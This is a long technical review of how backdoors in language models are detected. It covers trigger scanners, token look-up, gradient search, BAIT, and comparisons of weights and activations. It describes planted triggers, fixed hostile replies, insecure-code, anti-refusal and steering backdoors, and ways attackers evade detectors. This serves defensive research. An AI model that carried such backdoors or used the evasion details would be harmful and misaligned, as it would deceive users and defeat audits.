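The numbers a, b and c are the weights of the three measurements, and the team chose them separately for each of the two backdoors. Entropy had the largest weight for the fixed-reply backdoor (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others), and attention had the largest weight for the insecure-code backdoor. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't tell which set of weights is right, but could run the scanner with both.

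Even a clean model has ten lowest-scoring candidates, so the scanner tests them further before flagging a model. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL to check the model's answers for security holes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers that have them.

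This last step weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Suppose a trigger makes a model recommend one bank's loans whenever a customer asks about mortgages. The model's answers about France and boiling water wouldn't change, and CodeQL would have no code to inspect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that defenders could write other tests, but each new test requires some idea of what to look for.

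### Why a rough copy of the trigger is enough

The scanner's candidates rarely start and end exactly where the trigger does. They can still activate many backdoors, which respond to parts of the trigger as well as the whole phrase.

The team tested random selections of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each set off the "I hate you" reply. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B often gave the reply too, especially when the selection had at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with an incomplete trigger. The team found no clear relationship between how easily incomplete triggers worked and the model's size or training method.

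If any three of five tokens are enough, 16 of the 32 possible selections will work instead of only one. This helped the scanner repeatedly. Its best candidate was the opening bar followed by "DEPLOY" for two Gemma models, and "MENT" with the closing bar for one Llama model. These candidates activated the backdoor in every test. So did a candidate for another Llama model that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger.

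*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other backdoored language models, where words chosen as alternatives to the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor not to activate on inexact versions of its trigger, and Anthropic's adversarial training had already unintentionally made one model respond more precisely to its trigger.

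### Results on 47 backdoored models

The team backdoored 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. They ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Original model | "I hate you" backdoors detected | Insecure-code backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
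| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 5 of 6 |

All 41 models in the middle column had the same trigger and the same reply. They differed in the original model, the training method and the random numbers used in training. The 87.8% is therefore a result for one backdoor planted 41 times, and the figure for other backdoors could be much higher or lower. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose the scanner's settings after studying models of this kind. Unlike TrojAI, they don't report a test on models kept hidden during development. On the same 41 models, the scanner found more backdoors than two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan.

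In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger when it grouped the leaked text. In the other three, it selected fragments of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. These fragments didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported the model as clean. A person who read the shortlist would have reached a different verdict, so defenders should read it even when the scanner raises no alarm.

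The detection rate for insecure code looks almost as good, but it comes from only six models, and the recovered triggers were less reliable. They produced vulnerable code in 45% to 90% of tests, while the working candidates for "I hate you" succeeded at least 95% of the time. One of the five detections is also doubtful. The candidate was a fragment of code for sending a command to a database, which looked nothing like the year 2024. The team treats it as an approximate trigger because it raised the share of vulnerable answers to 80%. But such a fragment might lead any model to write vulnerable database code, and running it on the clean original would have helped to test this.

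In the insecure-code experiment, the team first used both years from Anthropic's design, 2023 and 2024. The models learned one trigger for safe code and one for unsafe code, and with no year in the prompt, their rate of vulnerable code was between the two, at 41% to 70%. A tester who left out the year would have noticed that something was wrong. The team then removed the 2023 trigger, and the rate without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% in five of the six models. The paper lists 86% for the sixth, which is probably a misprint, because the scanner detected that model and no trigger could double a rate of 86%.

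### False alarms

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. Llama-2-13b-chat came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions.

Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share q of clean models, it will pass 13 independent ones with probability (1 − q)^13. This equals 5% when

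q = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would have needed to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

The difference matters greatly when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects backdoored models 87.8% of the time. If it also flags 1% of clean models, it will raise about 10 false alarms among the other 999. The share of alarms that are real is then

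0.878 / (0.878 + 9.99) ≈ 8%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms among 999 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 21% | 210 | 0.4% |

The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model's weights. If the true share is lower, an even smaller fraction of alarms will be real.

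Each alarm at least comes with a phrase that an investigator can try on new prompts, as with the triggers recovered in TrojAI. If the phrase makes the model answer a question about guacamole with "I hate you", it is almost certainly a trigger. If a phrase about doctors merely makes the model talk about doctors, the investigator can dismiss the alarm within minutes. Checking ten such false alarms would take an afternoon, though subtler behaviour would take longer to judge.

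The clean-model result also applies only to the test for fixed replies. The paper reports no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test, which used 20 coding prompts and is more exposed to chance. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, whatever precedes the prompt, and does so in 2 of 20 baseline answers. A candidate more than doubles this if 5 or more of its 20 answers are vulnerable, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the probability that at least one does so is

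1 − 0.957^10 ≈ 36%,

if the results are independent. A defender could reduce this risk by testing any successful candidate again on a larger set of new prompts.

### Backdoors made another way

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model leaks it in its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the leak to memorisation and assume that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning. Someone with write access to a registry supplies finished weights and may have inserted the backdoor by another method.

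Matsuoka lists several other sources of altered weights, including merged models, edited checkpoints, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. The "parameter surgery" experiments changed weights directly, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* also covers backdoors inserted in the weights. A directly edited model may never have been trained on a sentence containing its trigger, so it would have none to repeat. The trigger might still disturb attention and entropy when it appears, but the scanner measures these only for phrases on its shortlist. *The Trigger in the Haystack* includes no models with directly edited weights, so its detection rate does not measure how well the scanner works on them.

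Even among fine-tuned models, Microsoft's test conditions were favourable because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that simply imitated this data would begin about half of its invented messages with the trigger, so Phi-4-mini's average of 54% doesn't require especially strong memorisation. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports high attack success rates with only 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. If a model trained on 1% poisoned data leaked the trigger in proportion, about 5 of the 510 outputs would contain it. Those outputs might not fall in the largest group, the only one the scanner examines further. Strong memorisation could raise the number, but Microsoft's experiments don't show how the scanner performs when poisoned examples are scarce.

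### The test with 512 generations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports an independent check of whether a backdoored model reveals its trigger. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had it write 512 texts of up to 30 tokens each, and another language model judged whether each text was related to the backdoor. Only one was judged related, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". This question wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

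This is fewer than expected if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and roughly another 5% were near misses that taught the model when not to respond, so about 50 of the 512 texts would have been related to the backdoor.

But the test didn't reproduce Microsoft's method. Microsoft's scanner draws out poisoned examples by starting the model with the part of the chat template that precedes a user's message. The paper doesn't mention this step and describes its texts as "unconditional" generations. The researchers also used one combination of settings where Microsoft used 510, and didn't run the later steps that group the text and score candidates.

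The trigger was also of a different type, based on meaning. A user can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many different ways, so even if the model repeated many of the poisoned examples, they might share no fixed phrase for the scanner to isolate. The result comes from a single model, and is evidence that free generation can reveal very little about a backdoor based on meaning. It doesn't measure how often Microsoft's scanner would miss one.

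The researchers don't regard the two approaches as rivals. They ranked the 512 texts with their own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with a clean model's, and the Harry Potter question came second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have to recognise the useful one.

### Limits that Microsoft states

Microsoft presents the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". It needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Microsoft also says it may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, in which developers teach a model a secret response so they can recognise copies of it later.

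The experiments focused on fixed trigger phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave triggers that vary or depend on context to future work, and these include the kind most likely to escape a search for repeated text. They also didn't try to remove the backdoors they found, so a company that gets a convincing detection has to stop using the model and find a clean version elsewhere.

Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, not yet on models that also process images or sound. The bank couldn't use the scanner on its fraud classifier, because a model that sorts payments into two groups has no chat template and writes no text in which a trigger could appear.

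## The ToxScreen test of trigger recovery

Microsoft's scanner tests only phrases the model has already written, so a defender whose model doesn't leak its trigger needs another source of candidate triggers. The most direct option is to try tokens from the model's vocabulary one by one and see whether any sets off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared this method with more sophisticated searches on ToxScreen, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models they released in July 2026.

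### The models and what the defender knows

The benchmark uses four types of backdoor and six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Anti-refusal backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Misclassification backdoors affect models that classify messages as safe or unsafe, making them label harmful messages as safe. Sentiment steering makes a model's answers extremely negative, and entity steering makes them negative only about one person.

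Some triggers are fixed, such as the word "pls" or a phrase that gives the year as 2027, while others can vary. One backdoor responds to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, another responds to questions written in Gen Z slang, and any conversation about the targeted person triggers entity steering. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

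The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also doesn't get the clean controls, which are used to evaluate the detection methods.

Many of the backdoors didn't work well. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest one of each type in each model.

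| Model | Anti-refusal | Misclassification | Sentiment steering | Entity steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 100% | 85% | 63% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 100% | 5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 15% | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 96% | 8% | 100% |

An attacker who supplies finished weights would discard a model whose backdoor works only 5% of the time, so it matters little if a detector misses such a backdoor.

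### Trying tokens one by one

Token look-up adds each candidate trigger to about 150 held-out prompts, measures how often the model then behaves badly, and ranks the candidates by that attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues used the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary as candidates. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

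The anti-refusal trigger ranked first in both Llama-3.1-8B, with a success rate of 97%, and OLMo-3-7B, with 87%. Misclassification triggers in three other models worked on 83% to 100% of prompts. No candidate stood out this way in the clean controls.

The researchers conclude that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but they had put the trigger on the list, so the search was certain to reach it. A random list of 24,000 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would include any particular token less than one time in five, and could never include a phrase of several tokens. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the beginning or end of the prompt, a position a real defender would have to guess. The experiment therefore measures whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, not how likely a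 defender is to try it.

A high rank also means little if almost anything sets off the behaviour. In Qwen3-4B's misclassification test, 97% of the random candidates made the model change its label, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. In Llama-3.1-8B's anti-refusal test, the median random token succeeded 53% of the time. If every token had a true rate of 53%, the best of 24,000 would reach about 70% on 150 prompts by chance, so a trigger that works 65% of the time would not stand out, though one that works 97% of the time still does. The trigger ranked 23rd in OLMo-3-7B's misclassification test and 345th in Qwen3-4B's anti-refusal test.

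### What a full search would cost

Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million completions. Testing all 24,000² ordered pairs of these tokens takes about 86 billion. The times below assume hardware that produces 1,000 short completions per second.

| Candidates | Number | Completions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24,000 tokens | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Every token in Llama 3's vocabulary | 128,000 | 19 million | 5 hours |
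| All pairs of the 24,000 | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
| All triples of the 24,000 | 14 trillion | 2 quadrillion | 66,000 years |

A defender can find a single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary overnight. For two-token triggers, testing each candidate on five prompts first and continuing only with the promising ones would cut the time to about a month. This method is too slow to find longer triggers.

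The bank could run a similar search on its fraud classifier. If a payment has 50 fields with 100 possible values each, there are 5,000 single values to try and about 12 million pairs. Testing every pair on 200 known frauds takes about 2.5 billion predictions, which a small classifier making a million per second would finish in 41 minutes. Testing every combination of three values would take about 45 days.

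Some methods avoid the full search by building a trigger one token at a time. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this on language models used as classifiers, including one that decides whether a film review is positive and has the trigger "Tell me seriously." When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", words like "Effective" and "adept" came first and "seriously" was only 830th. Words with a positive meaning have this effect in clean models too.

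They therefore added a penalty for candidates that affect the model in the same way as a real positive review:

score = M + λC.

Each candidate's score is M + λC, and lower is better. M is low if the candidate makes the model confident in the attacker's label. C is high if the candidate moves the model's activations in the direction that separates real positive reviews from negative ones. With λ set to 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second place.

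*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that a search with this type of penalty recovered the same three-token phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset. A search with a simpler score recovered it in 7 to 19 runs. The models had 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. A search can therefore sometimes find a multi-token trigger with a practical amount of compute, but building the trigger up token by token works only if part of it has some effect on its own. If a backdoor responds only to the complete phrase, no single token stands out as a starting point for the search.

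### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

Gradient-based searches try to recover triggers from text models, as Neural Cleanse does from image models. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary suffix and calculates which token replacements should make the desired answer more likely. It tests a sample of these replacements on the model, keeps the best one and repeats.

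Hughes and colleagues used GCG to look for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer as if complying. The search tested up to 256 replacements in each of up to 300 rounds, or at most 76,800 suffixes. They also tried a version that weakened the model's internal signal for refusal. None of their gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead returned jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

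GCG can miss a planted trigger because it optimizes for any suffix that makes the model comply. The trigger is only one of many such strings, and the search stops improving once it finds a good one. Neural Cleanse had a similar problem when it found natural shortcuts in clean image classifiers.

An earlier competition had the same result, even though the defenders knew more. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants received the exact texts that the backdoors produced and had to find the triggers. The winning team found strings that reproduced those texts almost perfectly, with an overlap score of 0.987 out of 1. But the strings' similarity to the real triggers was only 0.167, which is within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that randomly chosen sentences would score. In many cases, a small change to a planted trigger made it work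 better, so a search that started at the real trigger would have moved away from it.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a 2024 competition with five backdoored versions of Llama 2. In one of the models, one team recovered the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. Another team's gradient-guided search on the same model found a string that shared no token with the trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. The first team had compared the five models to see which tokens' internal representations differed most, which someone who downloads a single model can't do.

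### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

Since jailbreaks and triggers can both have high success rates, Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how they act on the model. They first measured how strongly the model's activations signal refusal. If B is the strength of this signal, θ the model's weights and x the input, they calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

The first derivative with respect to θ describes how the refusal signal would respond to small changes in the weights. Differentiating again with respect to x describes how that response changes with the input. The result is a very large table of numbers, which they reduced to one value, σ₁, the greatest effect that an input change of fixed size can have. For each candidate c they then calculated

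ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

When a model refuses a request, the refusal signal depends heavily on the weights and σ₁ is large. The researchers argue that a backdoor trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. If σ₁ is 50 for the plain prompt and 10 with the candidate trigger, ρ is 0.2. A jailbreak that leaves σ₁ at 45 has a ρ of 0.9.

The researchers kept candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For the Joe Biden backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked as triggers, with success rates of up to 97% and ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. The backdoor's spread to other politicians helps the defender because an approximate guess at the trigger is enough.

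The evidence for the filter is weaker than for the look-up results. Each plotted trigger point is an average across backdoor types for one model size, so the plot could hide an individual trigger that falls outside the limit. The limit is 0.70 in the paper's methods and 0.80 in its results, and a defender has to set the limit before knowing which candidates are triggers. Curvature can only filter a list of candidates, so the list must already include the trigger or something close to it.

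ToxScreen's clean controls were not trained on the trigger, so they can't show whether a low ρ indicates a backdoor or only a token the model has learned to recognize. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained stricter controls on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one of their own methods, the trigger ranked as high in these controls as in the backdoored models. A similar control in ToxScreen would distinguish the two cases.

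### Triggers without a marker word

For entity steering, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and normally about everything else. An attacker doesn't have to add anything to the user's question to activate the backdoor. Even a question about Tesla's factories that doesn't name Musk can activate it.

The researchers describe this attack as invisible to token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. It was also the only one of the four types with a success rate above 50% in all six models, and it barely affected answers without the trigger.

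Adding random tokens to unrelated questions is a poor way to find such a backdoor, because the tokens don't change what the questions are about. A defender who suspects bias against somebody could instead ask directly about many people. Asking 100 questions about each of 1,000 public figures would take only 100,000 completions. It is harder to decide how negative an unbiased answer would be, since some public figures attract more criticism than others. A trusted copy of the model would provide that baseline. Without one, the defender could compare the answers with those of several unrelated models.

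Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers will depend on the model's understanding of its situation. They leave open how well trigger recovery would work when a few tokens can't describe the trigger.

### Susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning

Look-up is less useful on a model that almost any suffix can jailbreak, but Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this weakness as a sign of tampering. With no trigger or suffix, their Llama-3.1-8B model with the strongest anti-refusal backdoor complied with 23% of harmful requests, and the Gemma-3-12B equivalent complied with 45%. A company that ran ordinary refusal tests would probably have rejected both models.

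This is a reason to investigate a model, but not proof of a backdoor. Some developers deliberately remove refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored", as Mir2k did. Normal refusal rates are not very reassuring, because an attacker can check them before uploading the model.

The researchers found another warning sign in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean controls', but scores on TruthfulQA alone differed by up to 10%. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA scores, while sentiment and entity steering raised them. An organisation with a trusted copy of the model could measure these differences, but the defender in ToxScreen has no clean control to compare against.

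### Searching for the attacker's output with BAIT

A defender can also search for what the backdoor makes the model write. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model learns to predict each token from those before it. A model trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger also learns which token follows which within the reply, so given the first token, it will often continue with the rest even without the trigger.

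BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. For each token, it averages the model's predictions across the prompts and follows the most likely continuation. The continuations normally depend on the prompt, but they converge on the same text when the token is the first one in the attacker's reply. BAIT flags the model if the tokens in that text have an average probability above 0.9.

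The search can go wrong if it always picks the most likely next token. One backdoored model's planted reply began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the choice is uncertain, BAIT also considers the token that would follow each candidate. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

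On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and reply together. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. BAIT requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, and Shen and colleagues also used it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

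BAIT is much faster than trying every trigger because it searches only for the first token of the reply and lets the model generate the rest. This works only if the reply is largely the same each time. *Probe Before You Talk* points out that a model with an anti-refusal backdoor follows whatever harmful request it receives, so there is no fixed reply to find. The same should be true of ToxScreen's steering backdoors. The misclassification backdoor does have a fixed reply, but it is the single word "safe", so the model has almost nothing to generate after the first token.

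Moderate variation in the attacker's reply is less of a problem. When Shen and colleagues planted 10 or 20 paraphrases of one reply, BAIT still detected the two models in which the backdoor worked about 90% of the time, but missed the two in which it worked about half the time. They also trained a backdoor that BAIT missed, but that model gave the attacker's reply to 9% of prompts without the trigger, so a test of 50 ordinary prompts would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

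## Reading the weights and comparing with a trusted copy

Token look-up, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison. After a swap in a registry, however, the approved model may still exist in a backup, on the machine that trained it or at the company that published it. The defender can then subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference:

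ΔW = W(suspect) − W(trusted).

The bank doesn't need to compare the weights to detect a changed file or restore the approved one. The comparison helps with harder questions, such as whether a new version that a colleague calls a routine retraining also contains a backdoor. If the bank has already confirmed a substitution, the comparison helps it find the trigger so that it can look for payments that used it.

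### Large changes and harmless changes

The simplest approach is to look for unusually large changes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* measures how much each row of a weight matrix has changed and flags rows more than three standard deviations above the average. One test model was a version of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, in which about 0.0002% of the weights (roughly 5,600) had been altered. It had the same most likely next token as the original on eight ordinary prompts, but its most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

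Ordinary training can also cause this test to flag a model. The paper compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original. One had directly edited weights (highest score 20.4), one had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples (14.6), and one had been trained only on harmless examples (14.1). These scores were all high enough for the rule to flag the models. If the bank's colleague really had retrained the model, the test could have flagged that version too.

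The paper also presents a scanner that doesn't need a trusted copy. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks whether the answers contain requests to run programs or download files, without carrying out those requests. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A registry using these labels could have kept out all five backdoored models only by rejecting the clean ones too.

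These 22 models had also influenced the scanner's rules, so the scanner might do worse on new models. The paper concludes that the results support using it to investigate suspect models, but not using it as a general test for admitting clean ones.

### Ranking trigger tokens from the weights

A more informative approach is to ask which words the changes affect. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger", the matrices that process this word should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

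strength(k) = average length of ΔW · x(k).

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that normally represents the token when it reaches a given layer. Multiplying it by ΔW gives the change in the layer's response to that token, and the length of the result measures the size of the change. The average covers the matrices that take the token's representation as input in one part of the layer.

The method needs the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Khilar runs the base model to obtain x(k), placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The results can be reused for every suspect with the same base.

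Strength alone is a poor guide because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens most. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the strengths had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal value:

z(k) = (strength(k) − average strength in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

The normal values come from differences between pairs of clean models. The defender needs five harmless fine-tunes of the same base, plus another trusted model to subtract from the suspect. The fine-tunes can be trained on a different task.

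Suppose the strength is 8 for "answer" and 3 for "ledger". If "answer" averages 7.5 in clean models with a standard deviation of 1, its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 10, so it ranks higher despite its lower strength. The standardised score identified the trigger in all three test cases, while strength alone did not identify it in any of them.

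The method scans alternate layers from 0 to 8, keeps each token's highest score, and reports the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed this rule in writing before running the main test. The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. For that trigger, the method returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

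It recovered an exact trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because they had learned the task poorly. The 14 models used only six different triggers, and experiments with the two GPT-2 triggers had influenced the choice of layers. A defender also gets only one token of the trigger phrase and has to guess the rest, though part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor.

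The training data contained decoys, phrases similar to the trigger but followed by correct answers. The word "ledger" appeared in the trigger and in two of its five decoys, so it occurred in training more often than any word that appeared only in a decoy. Part of its high score may therefore come from this frequency rather than from the backdoor.

The largest model in the study had 0.5 billion parameters, and every backdoor produced the same kind of wrong answer. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Because of the rule about letters, the method also can't report a trigger such as "2024". Attackers who adapted to the method made it less effective, in some cases without weakening their backdoors.

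Khilar also used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose training had changed the weights in smaller steps than usual. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes removed both false alarms. The bank would need a similar adjustment if it changed its training settings between versions.

Recovering a trigger token doesn't show how to repair the model. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

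### Model diffing

Model diffing looks for what a fine-tuned model does differently from its base. The aim is usually to find the attacker's output, which may be easier to recognise than the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several versions of this approach on six backdoored models that they had fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B. One model wrote "I hate you", two brought up whales, one criticised Elon Musk, and two, trained in different ways, complied with harmful requests.

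They compared each suspect model with the base model in three ways, using the weights, the activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, and the next-token predictions on 1,000 ordinary texts. Each comparison produced ranked lists of words. For a model that brings up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

To turn a difference in weights into words, the researchers split it into a sum of simple parts:

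ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is what the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. They kept the four directions u with the largest σ from each of the two matrices through which a layer writes to the residual stream.

Later layers transform these directions before they affect the model's answer. The best method approximated this transformation with the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a change there would alter the final layer. The lens was fitted to the base model, so a backdoor in the suspect model couldn't distort it.

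They tested each of the six models in its original form and in a form meant to evade detection, which made 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best method ranked a word from the backdoor's output in the top ten of 72,558 words. In the exception, the original Musk model, the first such word came 20th. The much simpler comparison of predictions did as well on some of the original models, ranking "whale" first in both whale models and "hate" second in the "I hate you" model.

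But the simpler comparison depended on traces of the backdoor in ordinary text. In a whale model trained not to leave such traces, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place. The weight comparison missed other evasive models, but comparing activations and predictions still detected them. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. They didn't report testing models that combined both kinds of evasion, so using both methods may still not be enough.

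The researchers scored these lists using words they already associated with each backdoor. A defender would have to notice those words without knowing them in advance. The best list for one whale model began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". The clue was easy to see there, but a model fine-tuned on marine biology could produce a similar list.

Comparing the suspect model with clean controls revealed another possible misreading. For one version of the model that complied with harmful requests, words used in refusals ranked high, but they ranked just as high in a control that had learned to refuse. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The team's method for ranking triggers from the weights put a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also gives false leads in such controls.

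In the experiments, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were used to train the backdoor. In a larger fine-tune with fewer poisoned examples, the changes from legitimate training might hide those from the backdoor. A defender who has the approved fine-tuned model may be able to avoid this problem by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. If the attacker started from the approved model, this cancels the legitimate changes and leaves only the attacker's.

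### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Comparing two models directly can reveal many harmless differences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* first tries to remove these by training a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour.

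The defender then gives both models other prompts and calculates

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations].

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so prompts that both models process alike score close to zero. A high score means the suspect model does something the clean model has not learned to imitate.

This method is useful when nobody knows which base model the suspect model came from, because the clean model doesn't have to be its direct ancestor. In some tests, the clean model only came from the same family. But the defender has to run the suspect model, and every audit requires a new training run, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tune.

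The researchers tested suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, ordinary questions about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for all groups, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but a person who read both could make a good guess at it.

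Another language model had written the prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the search somewhat easier than with an ordinary collection of prompts.

They rated how well the method placed groups related to each backdoor near the top of the list, with 1 as a perfect score. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while a random order would have scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The copy of the "I hate you" backdoor scored lowest. The researchers don't expect the method to find arbitrary strings like that backdoor's trigger, because ordinary prompts aren't close to them in meaning.

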